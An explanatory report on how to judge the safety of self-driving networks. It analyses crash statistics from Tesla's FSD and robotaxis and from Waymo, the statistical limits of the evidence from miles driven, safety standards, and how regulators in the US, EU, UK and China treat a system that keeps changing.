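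The mileage is plausible. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million miles through September, and Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week. If the crash counts are also right, the October record is much stronger than July's. The upper limit for injury crashes is 0.97 per million miles, a third of the 2.9 that Tesla expects of human drivers. The upper limit for airbag crashes is also 0.97, but that is closer to the human figure of 1.3.

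At least one federal report conflicts with the injury count. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas in September at about 29 miles an hour with two passengers. One passenger reported seeking medical care, and the federal entry lists a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may have left the case out because police data would rarely include a pothole incident. Counting it raises the upper limit to 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, still about half of Tesla's estimate for human drivers.

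That estimate needs to be checked as carefully as the crash count. According to DoNews, the robotaxi service runs from 6 a.m. to midnight and used to run shorter hours. If Tesla's police data include the early morning, when more drivers are drunk or tired, they will overstate how often people crash during the hours when the robotaxis run.

The October record is also too small to rank Tesla against Waymo. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about two in 3.1 million miles, but would have none about one time in eight. The 10 million "autonomous" miles that Kothari reported in December don't help yet, because some may have been supervised.

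### What a new release does to earlier evidence

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate. A retrained network may have a different rate, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free miles restarts with each release. Lambert reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a single version would need about 70 weeks to cover RAND's 275 million miles. Tesla would need more than nine years at its best weekly figure.

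Pooling the miles of all versions avoids the wait but can hide a bad release. Suppose earlier versions drove 100 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million, and a new version then drives 5 million miles with 2 per million. The pooled rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.57, although the new version's rate is four times as high. A company that looked at the new version separately would see ten injury crashes where it expected two or three, and would probably notice. Deaths are too rare for this kind of check.

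Ignoring the miles driven by earlier releases is too strict, because most releases change a network that already drives well. Bayesian inference can take those miles into account. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new driving network, and a generous one can lead to almost any conclusion.

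Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor states only one belief, for example a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this belief. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than an acceptable value p is at least

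θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

In this worst case, the remaining probability, 1 − θ, sits just above p, where the system is unacceptable but most likely to have produced a clean record. Setting p to the human death rate and ε to a tenth of it gives the following requirements for 95% confidence:

| Confidence beforehand that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles needed without a death |
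|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

With strong earlier evidence, the requirement falls to little more than a quarter of RAND's figure. With weak evidence it is higher than RAND's.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied how evidence about one version's reliability can support claims about the next. As a simple illustration, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version's death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse. Each belief has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the new version's death rate is also at most a tenth of the human rate. The new version then needs 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.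 If the assessor is only 55% confident that the new version is no worse, the combined figure drops to 50% and the old version's record does not reduce the miles needed.

The result assumes that the new version drives on similar roads in similar traffic, and that failures occur independently at a steady rate. It also depends on the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, meaning that its total rate of fatal failures is no higher. That belief needs support from tests that would detect a regression, because fixing one fault doesn't show that the total rate hasn't risen. It is harder to support for an end-to-end network than for software in which engineers changed one module.

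The 95% confidence in the old version also needs evidence. Showing a death rate one-tenth of the human rate from road miles alone would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, so most of the confidence has to come from simulation, track tests and the analysis of near misses.

### Why supervised miles cannot settle unsupervised safety

Tesla has billions of supervised miles, far more than RAND's calculation requires. But a supervised crash usually takes two failures, one by the system and one by the driver:

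supervised crash rate = rate of dangerous system errors × share that drivers fail to catch

A dangerous error here is one that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. Very different systems can have the same supervised crash rate, as in this invented example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | One every 1,000 miles | One every 100,000 miles |
| Errors the driver misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
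| Crashes with a driver | One every million miles | One every million miles |
| Crashes without a driver | One every 1,000 miles | One every 100,000 miles |

The figures for drivers are plausible. System A makes a mistake every few weeks, which keeps its drivers alert, while System B drives well for so long that many stop watching. Without drivers, A would crash a hundred times as often as B, and even B would crash too often to serve as a robotaxi.

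More supervised driving doesn't help tell the systems apart. Over 10 billion miles, the total Musk named as a training requirement, either system would have about 10,000 crashes. Tesla would then know the supervised crash rate to within about 2%, but that rate would be about the same for both systems.

To separate the system's performance from the driver's, a developer has to count the errors that drivers caught. It can replay takeovers in a simulator to estimate which ones prevented a crash, or pay trained drivers to record every error. Supervised driving is more useful for showing that a system is not ready to drive alone than for showing that it is, because a few takeovers that clearly prevented crashes can be enough evidence.

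Crash rates also depend on what the driver is doing. At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that Tesla would look at the safety statistics and, within a month or two, essentially allow drivers to text, according to the Reuters investigation in Carrier Management. Six months later, Tesla had not made the change. The statistics came from drivers who were supposed to watch the road, so they can't show how often FSD would crash with drivers who were looking at a phone.

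### From ten times safer to about three

Statistics from supervised driving can answer the narrower question of whether people who use FSD crash less often than people who don't. In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was ten times safer. Reuters found that Tesla had compared crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many crashes that require a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag, so the federal figures included milder crashes that Tesla's count left out.

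Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the comparison for Reuters, using airbag crashes for both Teslas and other vehicles. On that basis, Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot system travelled about three times as far between crashes as other vehicles. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it. The new figure corrects only one of several problems with the comparison, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer.

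In November 2025, Tesla revised its method to exclude Autopilot, which is meant for highways, and claimed that FSD was seven times safer than the average driver. By November 2026, it was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to Motorhead. If the airbag mismatch inflates the sevenfold figure by the same factor of about three, the corrected figure is a little over two.

Tesla calculates its human benchmark by dividing all the miles Americans drive by the number of vehicles in the federal sample of tow-away crashes. In its published methodology, the company argues that this sample is the closest match to its own "major collisions", since another federal database consists mostly of minor crashes and a third covers only deaths. But the tow-away data also record whether an airbag deployed, as Reuters pointed out, so Tesla could have selected only the crashes that match its own.

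The federal sources don't divide crashes and miles into highway and other driving the way Tesla does, so Tesla applies the split from its own manually driven cars to the national average. It also estimates the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in manually driven Teslas. The "U.S. average" for minor collisions therefore depends partly on Tesla's own data and adds little independent evidence about other cars.

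Tesla considers the most direct comparison to be between its cars on FSD and its cars under manual control. This removes differences in vehicle age and in how Tesla collects the data. The comparison group is also large, since manually driven Teslas cover more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States. But drivers still choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off at difficult junctions, the hardest driving counts as manual, even after Tesla separates highways from other roads.

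Crash rates also depend on the rule for assigning crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, uses 30 seconds. Senator Markey's office objected in a 2026 letter that dangerous behaviour by the system can force a driver to take over just before a crash. Suppose FSD enters a junction on red, and the driver takes control and is hit eight seconds later. Tesla's rule counts this as a manual crash, which lowers the FSD rate and raises the manual rate Tesla compares it with. The longer window, however, includes some crashes that the driver alone caused. Tesla could publish crash rates for both windows.

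The letter adds that Tesla learns of crashes through the car's own data connection, which a severe crash can destroy. Some of the worst crashes may therefore be missing from Tesla's data, though the same problem affects manually driven Teslas.

### How much age and road type could matter

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to figures Reuters cites. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. Phil Koopman told Reuters that any new car is "dramatically safer" than a 12-year-old one.

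Insurance data give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results:

| Waymo's reduction in | Against all human-driven cars | Against the latest human-driven cars |
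|---|---|---|
| Property-damage claims | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily-injury claims | 92% | 90% |

If Waymo's injury claim rate was 8% of the overall human rate and 10% of the rate for newer cars, then newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than average. They had about a seventh fewer property damage claims. These estimates come from rounded percentages, and liability claims are a different measure from airbag crashes. They suggest that vehicle age matters but would not account for a threefold difference by itself.

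Road type could account for more. Motorhead reports that non-highway driving made up 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report, so about 60% of the miles were on highways. If crashes are three times as common per mile on other roads, and highways carry a third of all American driving, cars on FSD would travel 1.3 times as far between crashes as the average car while driving no better on either kind of road. Benedetti's figure also included Autopilot, which would have raised the highway share further.

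Together, such corrections could remove about half of the threefold difference. The rest would still include any effect of the drivers' choices, the five-second rule and missing data. Outsiders can't calculate those effects because Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret. FSD with an attentive driver may well be safer than a driver alone, but the published figures don't establish it, and they don't support a factor of seven or nine.

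### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's statistics cover cars without a human driver, so they are direct evidence about unsupervised driving. Waymo also matches its crashes more closely to human drivers' crashes.

| | Tesla's FSD statistics | Waymo's statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The system, with a driver supervising | The system alone |
| Crashes counted | Mainly those with an airbag deployment | Injury, serious-injury and airbag crashes, each separately |
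| Human benchmark | Tow-away crashes nationwide, and manually driven Teslas | The same kinds of crash in the same cities |
| Roads | Highway and other roads, with the national split estimated | Surface streets, weighted by where Waymo drives |
| Vehicle age | Unadjusted in the national comparison | Unadjusted in the main comparison, but tested in the insurance study |
| Time window | Five seconds | Based on federal reports, which use 30 seconds |
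| Outside checks | No peer review, and crash data secret | Peer-reviewed studies, with crash report numbers to download |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), describes their method and reports results for 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (87% to 99%).

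Waymo has since used the same approach to update the figures on its website, which now cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The crash counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes. The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
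| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size, so any serious doubt must be about the benchmark. Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. That estimate is national and may not fit each city, but without the correction the reduction would still be about 74%.

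Waymo also adjusts each city's human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison fairer but greatly changes the percentages. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, while the adjusted human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. The larger reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from its higher benchmark. Even if that benchmark were twice the true human rate, Waymo's rate there would be 80% lower than the human one.

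The human average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. The benchmark excludes freeways. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data for human drivers leave out comparable cases. For example, it doesn't count a crash in which a car behind the Waymo swerves to avoid it and hits someone else.

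### An independent check

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote in January 2026 that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Six months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison for Waymo.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles and 900,509 in about 222 billion human-driven miles, or 1.3 and 4.1 crashes per million miles. Allowing only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction could be between about 60% and 76%.

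The institute found an 81% reduction in injury crashes (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026), almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's overall result depends on its choice of method. But both analyses have the weakness of relying on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

The results by city were less even. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. But the Austin figure came from only 555,000 miles, in which a driver at the overall human rate would have about two crashes, so one crash more or less would have changed Waymo's rate by about half. Waymo's later data for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes.

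None of this yet settles how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. If its cars kept up their usual pace, Waymo's total passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July 2026. But that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's published rate combines deaths with serious injuries, so the rate alone doesn't show whether anyone died. A single death in those three crashes would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. The miles also come from many software versions since 2020, so they describe Waymo's past record better than the risk of its current release.

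### Federal crash reports without mileage

For other companies, outsiders depend mainly on crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. Senator Markey points out in his letter that NHTSA doesn't require companies to state how many vehicles they operate or how many miles those vehicles drive. The reports can alert the agency to a fault, but without mileage they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. IIHS could make its comparison only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

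The choice of benchmark can more than double the apparent gap between robotaxis and human drivers. In February, Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes of Tesla's Austin robotaxis over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. That rate is about four times Tesla's figure for its human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and more than eight times an NHTSA estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles.

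Both comparisons probably overstate the difference, because robotaxi reports include very minor contact. IIHS judged 22% of 736 reported Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would be that serious, or one per 260,000 miles. Three crashes are too few to show whether the robotaxis were better or worse than human drivers, and safety monitors were in the cars for most of that period.

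Raw crash counts can also mislead when mileage changes. Tesla's robotaxis appear to have crashed half as often per mile after July, even though driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead argues from these counts that the robotaxis became less safe, but mileage rose even faster. Tesla reported about 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and nearly 2 million by the end of September. That works out at nine crashes in somewhat more than 380,000 miles up to the end of July, and 15 in roughly 1.5 million miles afterwards. With so few crashes, the drop in the rate could be chance.

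The gaps are even wider for customers' cars. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counts 236 reported crashes in July 2026 in Teslas using driver assistance, four of them fatal. Motorhead finds that airbag crashes in the first nine months of 2026 rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads compared with a year earlier. FSD mileage also grew quickly, doubling between January and late April. The crash counts include Autopilot, but Tesla's running total of miles covers only FSD, so dividing crashes by miles gives a misleading rate.

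Crash reports that lack mileage can still be used to compare the kinds of crash each company has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports on driverless cars. If one kind of crash becomes rarer faster than the rest, its share of all crashes falls. Intersection collisions make up 8% of Waymo's injury crashes, while they would be expected to make up 39% for human drivers over the same distance. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of the human ones, even though Waymo has about half as many per mile. A large share of rear-end crashes therefore doesn't mean that a system causes more of them, and the method can't show whether a company's cars are safer overall.

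Motorhead also found five crashes in the reports in which a remote operator was steering a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. No such case appears in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox. These crashes belong in the record of Tesla's service because passengers face the risk whoever is steering. But if remote operators take over in the hardest situations, the service's crash rate reflects their driving as well as the network's, and the miles they drive don't show that the network could have driven them alone.

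## How safety standards and regulators treat a network that keeps changing

Car safety law developed around products that engineers can describe completely. A rule sets a requirement, such as a maximum stopping distance, and an inspector tests whether a car identical to those on sale meets it. If a part turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer recalls the affected cars and replaces it.

An end-to-end network doesn't fit this pattern. Engineers can require a car to stop for a school bus, but whether it stops depends on parameters that training fitted to selected video. Much of the specification therefore lies in the choice of clips and labels. The product also changes by remote update, often faster than an authority can examine it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, examined Tesla's FSD for more than 18 months before approving it in April 2026. In that time, a company that released a new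 network every month would have replaced the one it submitted about 18 times.

### Hazards when nothing is broken

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, covers malfunctions such as a short circuit or a software crash. But a driving network can cause a collision even when every component works as designed, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts the system enough to look at a phone.

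Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system handles them safely. Developers must fix or restrict the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A data flywheel suits this search because a large fleet encounters situations that engineers would not have listed.

A scenario's classification as safe or hazardous applies to only one version of the network, because retraining can make a scenario hazardous even if the old network handled it safely. The developer therefore has to retest all known scenarios with each release and keep searching for unknown ones.

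### Tracing a requirement from hazard to test

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it treat a dataset as a safety-critical product. They write requirements for it, design and build it, check it against the requirements, confirm that it suits its purpose and maintain it as conditions change. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm turned these steps into a framework for data flywheels.

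Engineers derive the requirements from a hazard analysis. In a fault tree, they start from an accident, such as a car hitting a pedestrian at night, and work back to possible causes, such as too few night-time pedestrians in the training data. In a hazard and operability study, they apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset and ask what would happen in each case.

The framework's worked example concerns a network that assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as "pedestrian" or "road":

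| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | High-contrast light and shadow hide a pedestrian from the network |
| Requirements for the dataset | At least 10,000 images, all fully labelled, with labelled pedestrians no more than 70% hidden |
| Check of the dataset | A set of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have labels, and a pedestrian who is 70.1% hidden fails too |
| Test of the network | Engineers generate dangerous shadow scenes in a simulator and add them to the test set |

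With such a chain, a reviewer can find out which data support a safety claim. The check also catches the 1,500 unlabelled images, which could have taught the network to treat pedestrians as background.

The example's requirements are still too weak to show much about safety. All 10,000 images could show the same sunny street. A dataset could meet the 70% limit with every pedestrian in full view, and the limit would exclude a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car. A better requirement would set a minimum number of pedestrians for each degree of concealment. By the rule of three, about 300 independent test images without a miss would show that a network overlooks fewer than 1% of pedestrians who are 50% to 70% hidden.

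Abbaspour and colleagues also describe the shadow hazard in two opposite ways, first as the network mistaking a shadow for an obstacle and later as the network missing a pedestrian. Each error needs its own test, because training a network to ignore shadows could make it miss more people standing in them.

The standard also requires training and test data to be independent. Abbaspour and colleagues rate nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset as not addressing this property. For nuScenes, the rating is consistent with researchers' finding that the training and test streets overlap.

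An end-to-end network makes the chain harder to build. Engineers can check whether a pixel label is correct, but a requirement for driving would be something like "slow down where a person might step out", and the training data contain only what drivers did. The framework also includes the principle that changing anything changes everything, so developers have to document how new data affect the whole system. With a data flywheel, they would have to do this for every release. Software can recount the images in minutes, but someone has to judge whether the new dataset represents the roads where the cars will drive.

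### Safety cases that have to survive an update

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it suits robotaxis better than FSD in customers' cars. It requires the developer to present a safety case, which an independent assessor reviews, but it sets no maximum crash rate or braking distance.

A developer's main claim might be that its robotaxi is acceptably safe in one city. A supporting claim might be that the robotaxi stops for school buses, with simulations, track tests and road records as evidence. The developer also has to choose measurements that can show when an assumption has failed. For example, if the argument assumes that remote assistants correctly identify a bus's signals, the developer has to measure how often they do.

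After a company retrains its network, the old track tests cover a version the cars no longer use. Evidence about the development process stays valid longer. For example, the company can show that it keeps training clips separate from test clips and releases updates in stages. A good process makes a bad release less likely, but it can't show that the latest release is safe. A safety case for a data flywheel therefore needs evidence about the process and new tests of each version.

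All four standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them afterwards. Tesla can therefore release a software update in the United States without prior approval (Electrek, 2026). The federal safety standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and don't test how well software drives.

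Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, shows that a regulator's checks can begin as late as the day a vehicle enters service. Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, after certifying that they met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency will examine how much the certification relied on Tesla's decision that certain standards did not apply.

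NHTSA depends on crash reports, complaints and defect investigations to identify faults in driving. An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and can continue with a more detailed engineering analysis. If the agency finds an unreasonable safety risk, it can seek a recall, which for software may be a remote update like any other.

NHTSA has two large defect investigations into FSD. The first, opened in October 2024, covered about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility, according to Sina Auto (新浪汽车). The second, from October 2025, covers traffic violations. It includes six reports of cars using FSD that entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle, and four of the six involved injuries. Tesla did not comment when the agency announced the second investigation, but it updated the software that week.

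Both investigations were still open in June 2026, according to *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for road safety. By then the first had lasted 20 months, during which Tesla had moved from version 12 to version 14. A finding that the old version had a defect would not establish that the new one has it, but the agency can't assume that retraining has removed it either.

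Earlier faults led to recalls, including Tesla's in 2022 and 2023 for rolling stops and other traffic violations. In 2022, Tesla could remove the function that produced rolling stops. When a fault comes from a trained network, there may be no separate function to remove, and NHTSA has to judge the repair by how the cars drive afterwards.

Investigations of single crashes are narrower in scope. NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In July 2026, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). With access to the car's data, investigators can therefore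 find evidence that the software was at fault or that it was not.

### The Senate letter

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to examine Tesla's safety claims, citing Reuters' findings about Tesla's crash comparisons. They asked whether the agency had ever evaluated those claims or requested the data behind them. They also asked why it let Tesla withhold crash details as confidential business information, which they said no other reporting company regularly did. They requested answers by 6 July.

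The senators want companies to report mileage, fleet size, crash severity, road type and driving conditions, along with the data and methods behind any safety claim they make publicly. They also want companies to report events that don't end in a crash, such as traffic violations, sudden stops and dangerous encounters with pedestrians or school buses. NHTSA had described its crash-reporting order as a way to get early warning of defects, not to compare companies.

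Mileage would be easy to report, since companies already record it. Non-crash events need more careful definitions, because otherwise a company that detects sudden stops thoroughly would look worse than one that misses most of them. The letter also leaves out the miles driven on each software version, which matter for a changing network because the fleet's average can hide a bad release.

### How the Netherlands approved FSD

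In the European Union, an authority in one member state has to approve a vehicle or system before anyone may use it on the road. UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. The driver stays legally responsible. The manufacturer has to report safety-critical incidents promptly and report on the system's performance at least once a year.

ETSC argued in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that FSD appeared to go beyond even the coming amendments to this regulation. EU law has an exemption procedure for such cases. According to Traficom, Finland's transport agency, the applicant has to show that the new technology is at least as safe as the current rules require.

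The Dutch approval involved more than 400 requirements (The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026)). RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The authority also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe, and compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas that lacked it. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the figures and reviewed the statistics.

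Comparing recent Teslas with each other avoids the difference in vehicle age that distorts Tesla's American figures. But 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) is too short a distance to compare crash rates. Even with no crashes, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate would be 2.7 per million miles, well above the 1.61 airbag crashes in Waymo's human benchmark. RDW's conclusion presumably rests on more common events, such as hard braking, and on its own tests. Outsiders can't check this, because RDW treats parts of the file as commercially sensitive and Tesla asked for the file to stay sealed (Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

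According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the system by June "without any relevant incidents". Tesla's American figure for its human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would mean about 65 minor collisions over that distance. Even a much safer system would probably have had a few, so "relevant" seems to exclude some crashes.

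RDW weakened its safety claim within about two months. When it announced the approval, it wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it wrote that the system was "at least as safe".

ETSC wants independent evidence that drivers stay attentive over months of ordinary use. In its letter, ETSC notes that the NTSB had linked overreliance on driver assistance to two fatal crashes, and that Dutch drivers had filmed FSD crossing solid lane lines. Europe has no independent, continent-wide body like the NTSB to investigate such systems.

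### The figures Tesla gave to European regulators

A Reuters review of official correspondence found that Tesla had shown regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands its own US safety statistics, including the claim that cars using FSD travel seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. Traffic-safety researchers called the figures misleading (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*).

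A Tesla policy manager also wrote to Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, this estimate assumed that Teslas using FSD replaced every vehicle in the United States. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so FSD would have to prevent roughly four deaths in five. The Swedish Transport Agency replied that it would "look behind headline figures". After a debate in the Dutch parliament, RDW published an explanation in which it stressed that it did not rely solely on information from the manufacturer.

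RDW also says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, the American investigations don't prove that the European version has the same faults, and American crash statistics don't show that it is safe.

A second set of documents, emails obtained by Reuters, raises questions about the review itself. Lambert (2026) summarises them in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW, the Dutch regulator, that Tesla's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether vehicle tests began that month. In April 2025, Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of work. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should suffice without an inspector present, and RDW offered to watch some of the tests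 remotely.

When Tesla objected to a meeting about remote updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not "question the quality and process" for them. That process deserves particular scrutiny when a system keeps changing. RDW may have had a reason not to question it, since UN Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to hold a separate certificate for how they manage software updates. The emails show that Tesla applied pressure and won concessions, but not that RDW approved an unsafe system. RDW also did extensive testing of its own.

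### Approving a change, and the European vote

Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer must check before each update whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the authority must assess the change first. In November 2026, for example, RDW approved a cut in how far Tesla's system may exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10% (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, this lowered the system's maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. RDW also approved a new name for the system, Tesla Assisted Driving.

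An inspector can verify a speed cap with a few test drives, but a retrained network is much harder to assess. The company may describe the change as "better handling of cyclists", but the new parameters could affect any part of the driving. RDW has temporarily moved Tesla from yearly to monthly reporting, which helps because a yearly report could average results from a dozen releases.

The Dutch approval is provisional, and member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to extend it to the whole EU. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the extension needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals in the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries.

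In June, a Swedish authority recommended that Sweden vote against EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software unless Tesla made changes, mainly because of speeding (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026). Germany's transport minister supported quick approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). France had objected to the speeding and the driver monitoring, but after Tesla lowered the speed margin and tightened the monitoring, it announced on 4 December that it would vote yes. The European Commission has confirmed further conditions (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

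The vote will affect other manufacturers too. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if it passes, the Commission must propose matching amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC objects that governments are making general policy in private, with no formal role for outside groups. Still, Tesla changed the system in response to governments that had not yet agreed to it.

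### Unsupervised driving, Britain and China

The UN has separate rules for unsupervised driving. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives by itself under set conditions and must hand control back to the driver safely. UN negotiators have also drafted broader rules for automated driving, which combine tests with a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring once vehicles are in use.

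Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver's crash rate. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and regulators can restrict or withdraw the authorisation. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. ETSC finds that the EU lacks this kind of role. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

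Since February 2025, China has required carmakers to file remote updates with the authorities before sending them to cars, and updates that change important functions may also need approval. In April 2025, soon after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the industry ministry told manufacturers to update less often and to stop using customers to test unfinished driver-assistance features.

This protects people from being included in a test they did not choose. But companies must then replace early-access customers with professional test drivers, who cover far fewer miles. Claims Journal reports that Tesla began sending its software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026, a day after Musk said he expected regulatory approval there that month.

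| | Before first use | Before an update | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle | No approval needed | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| European Union | An authority approves the system, and member states vote on exemptions | Approval if the update affects an approved feature | Incident and performance reports to the authority |
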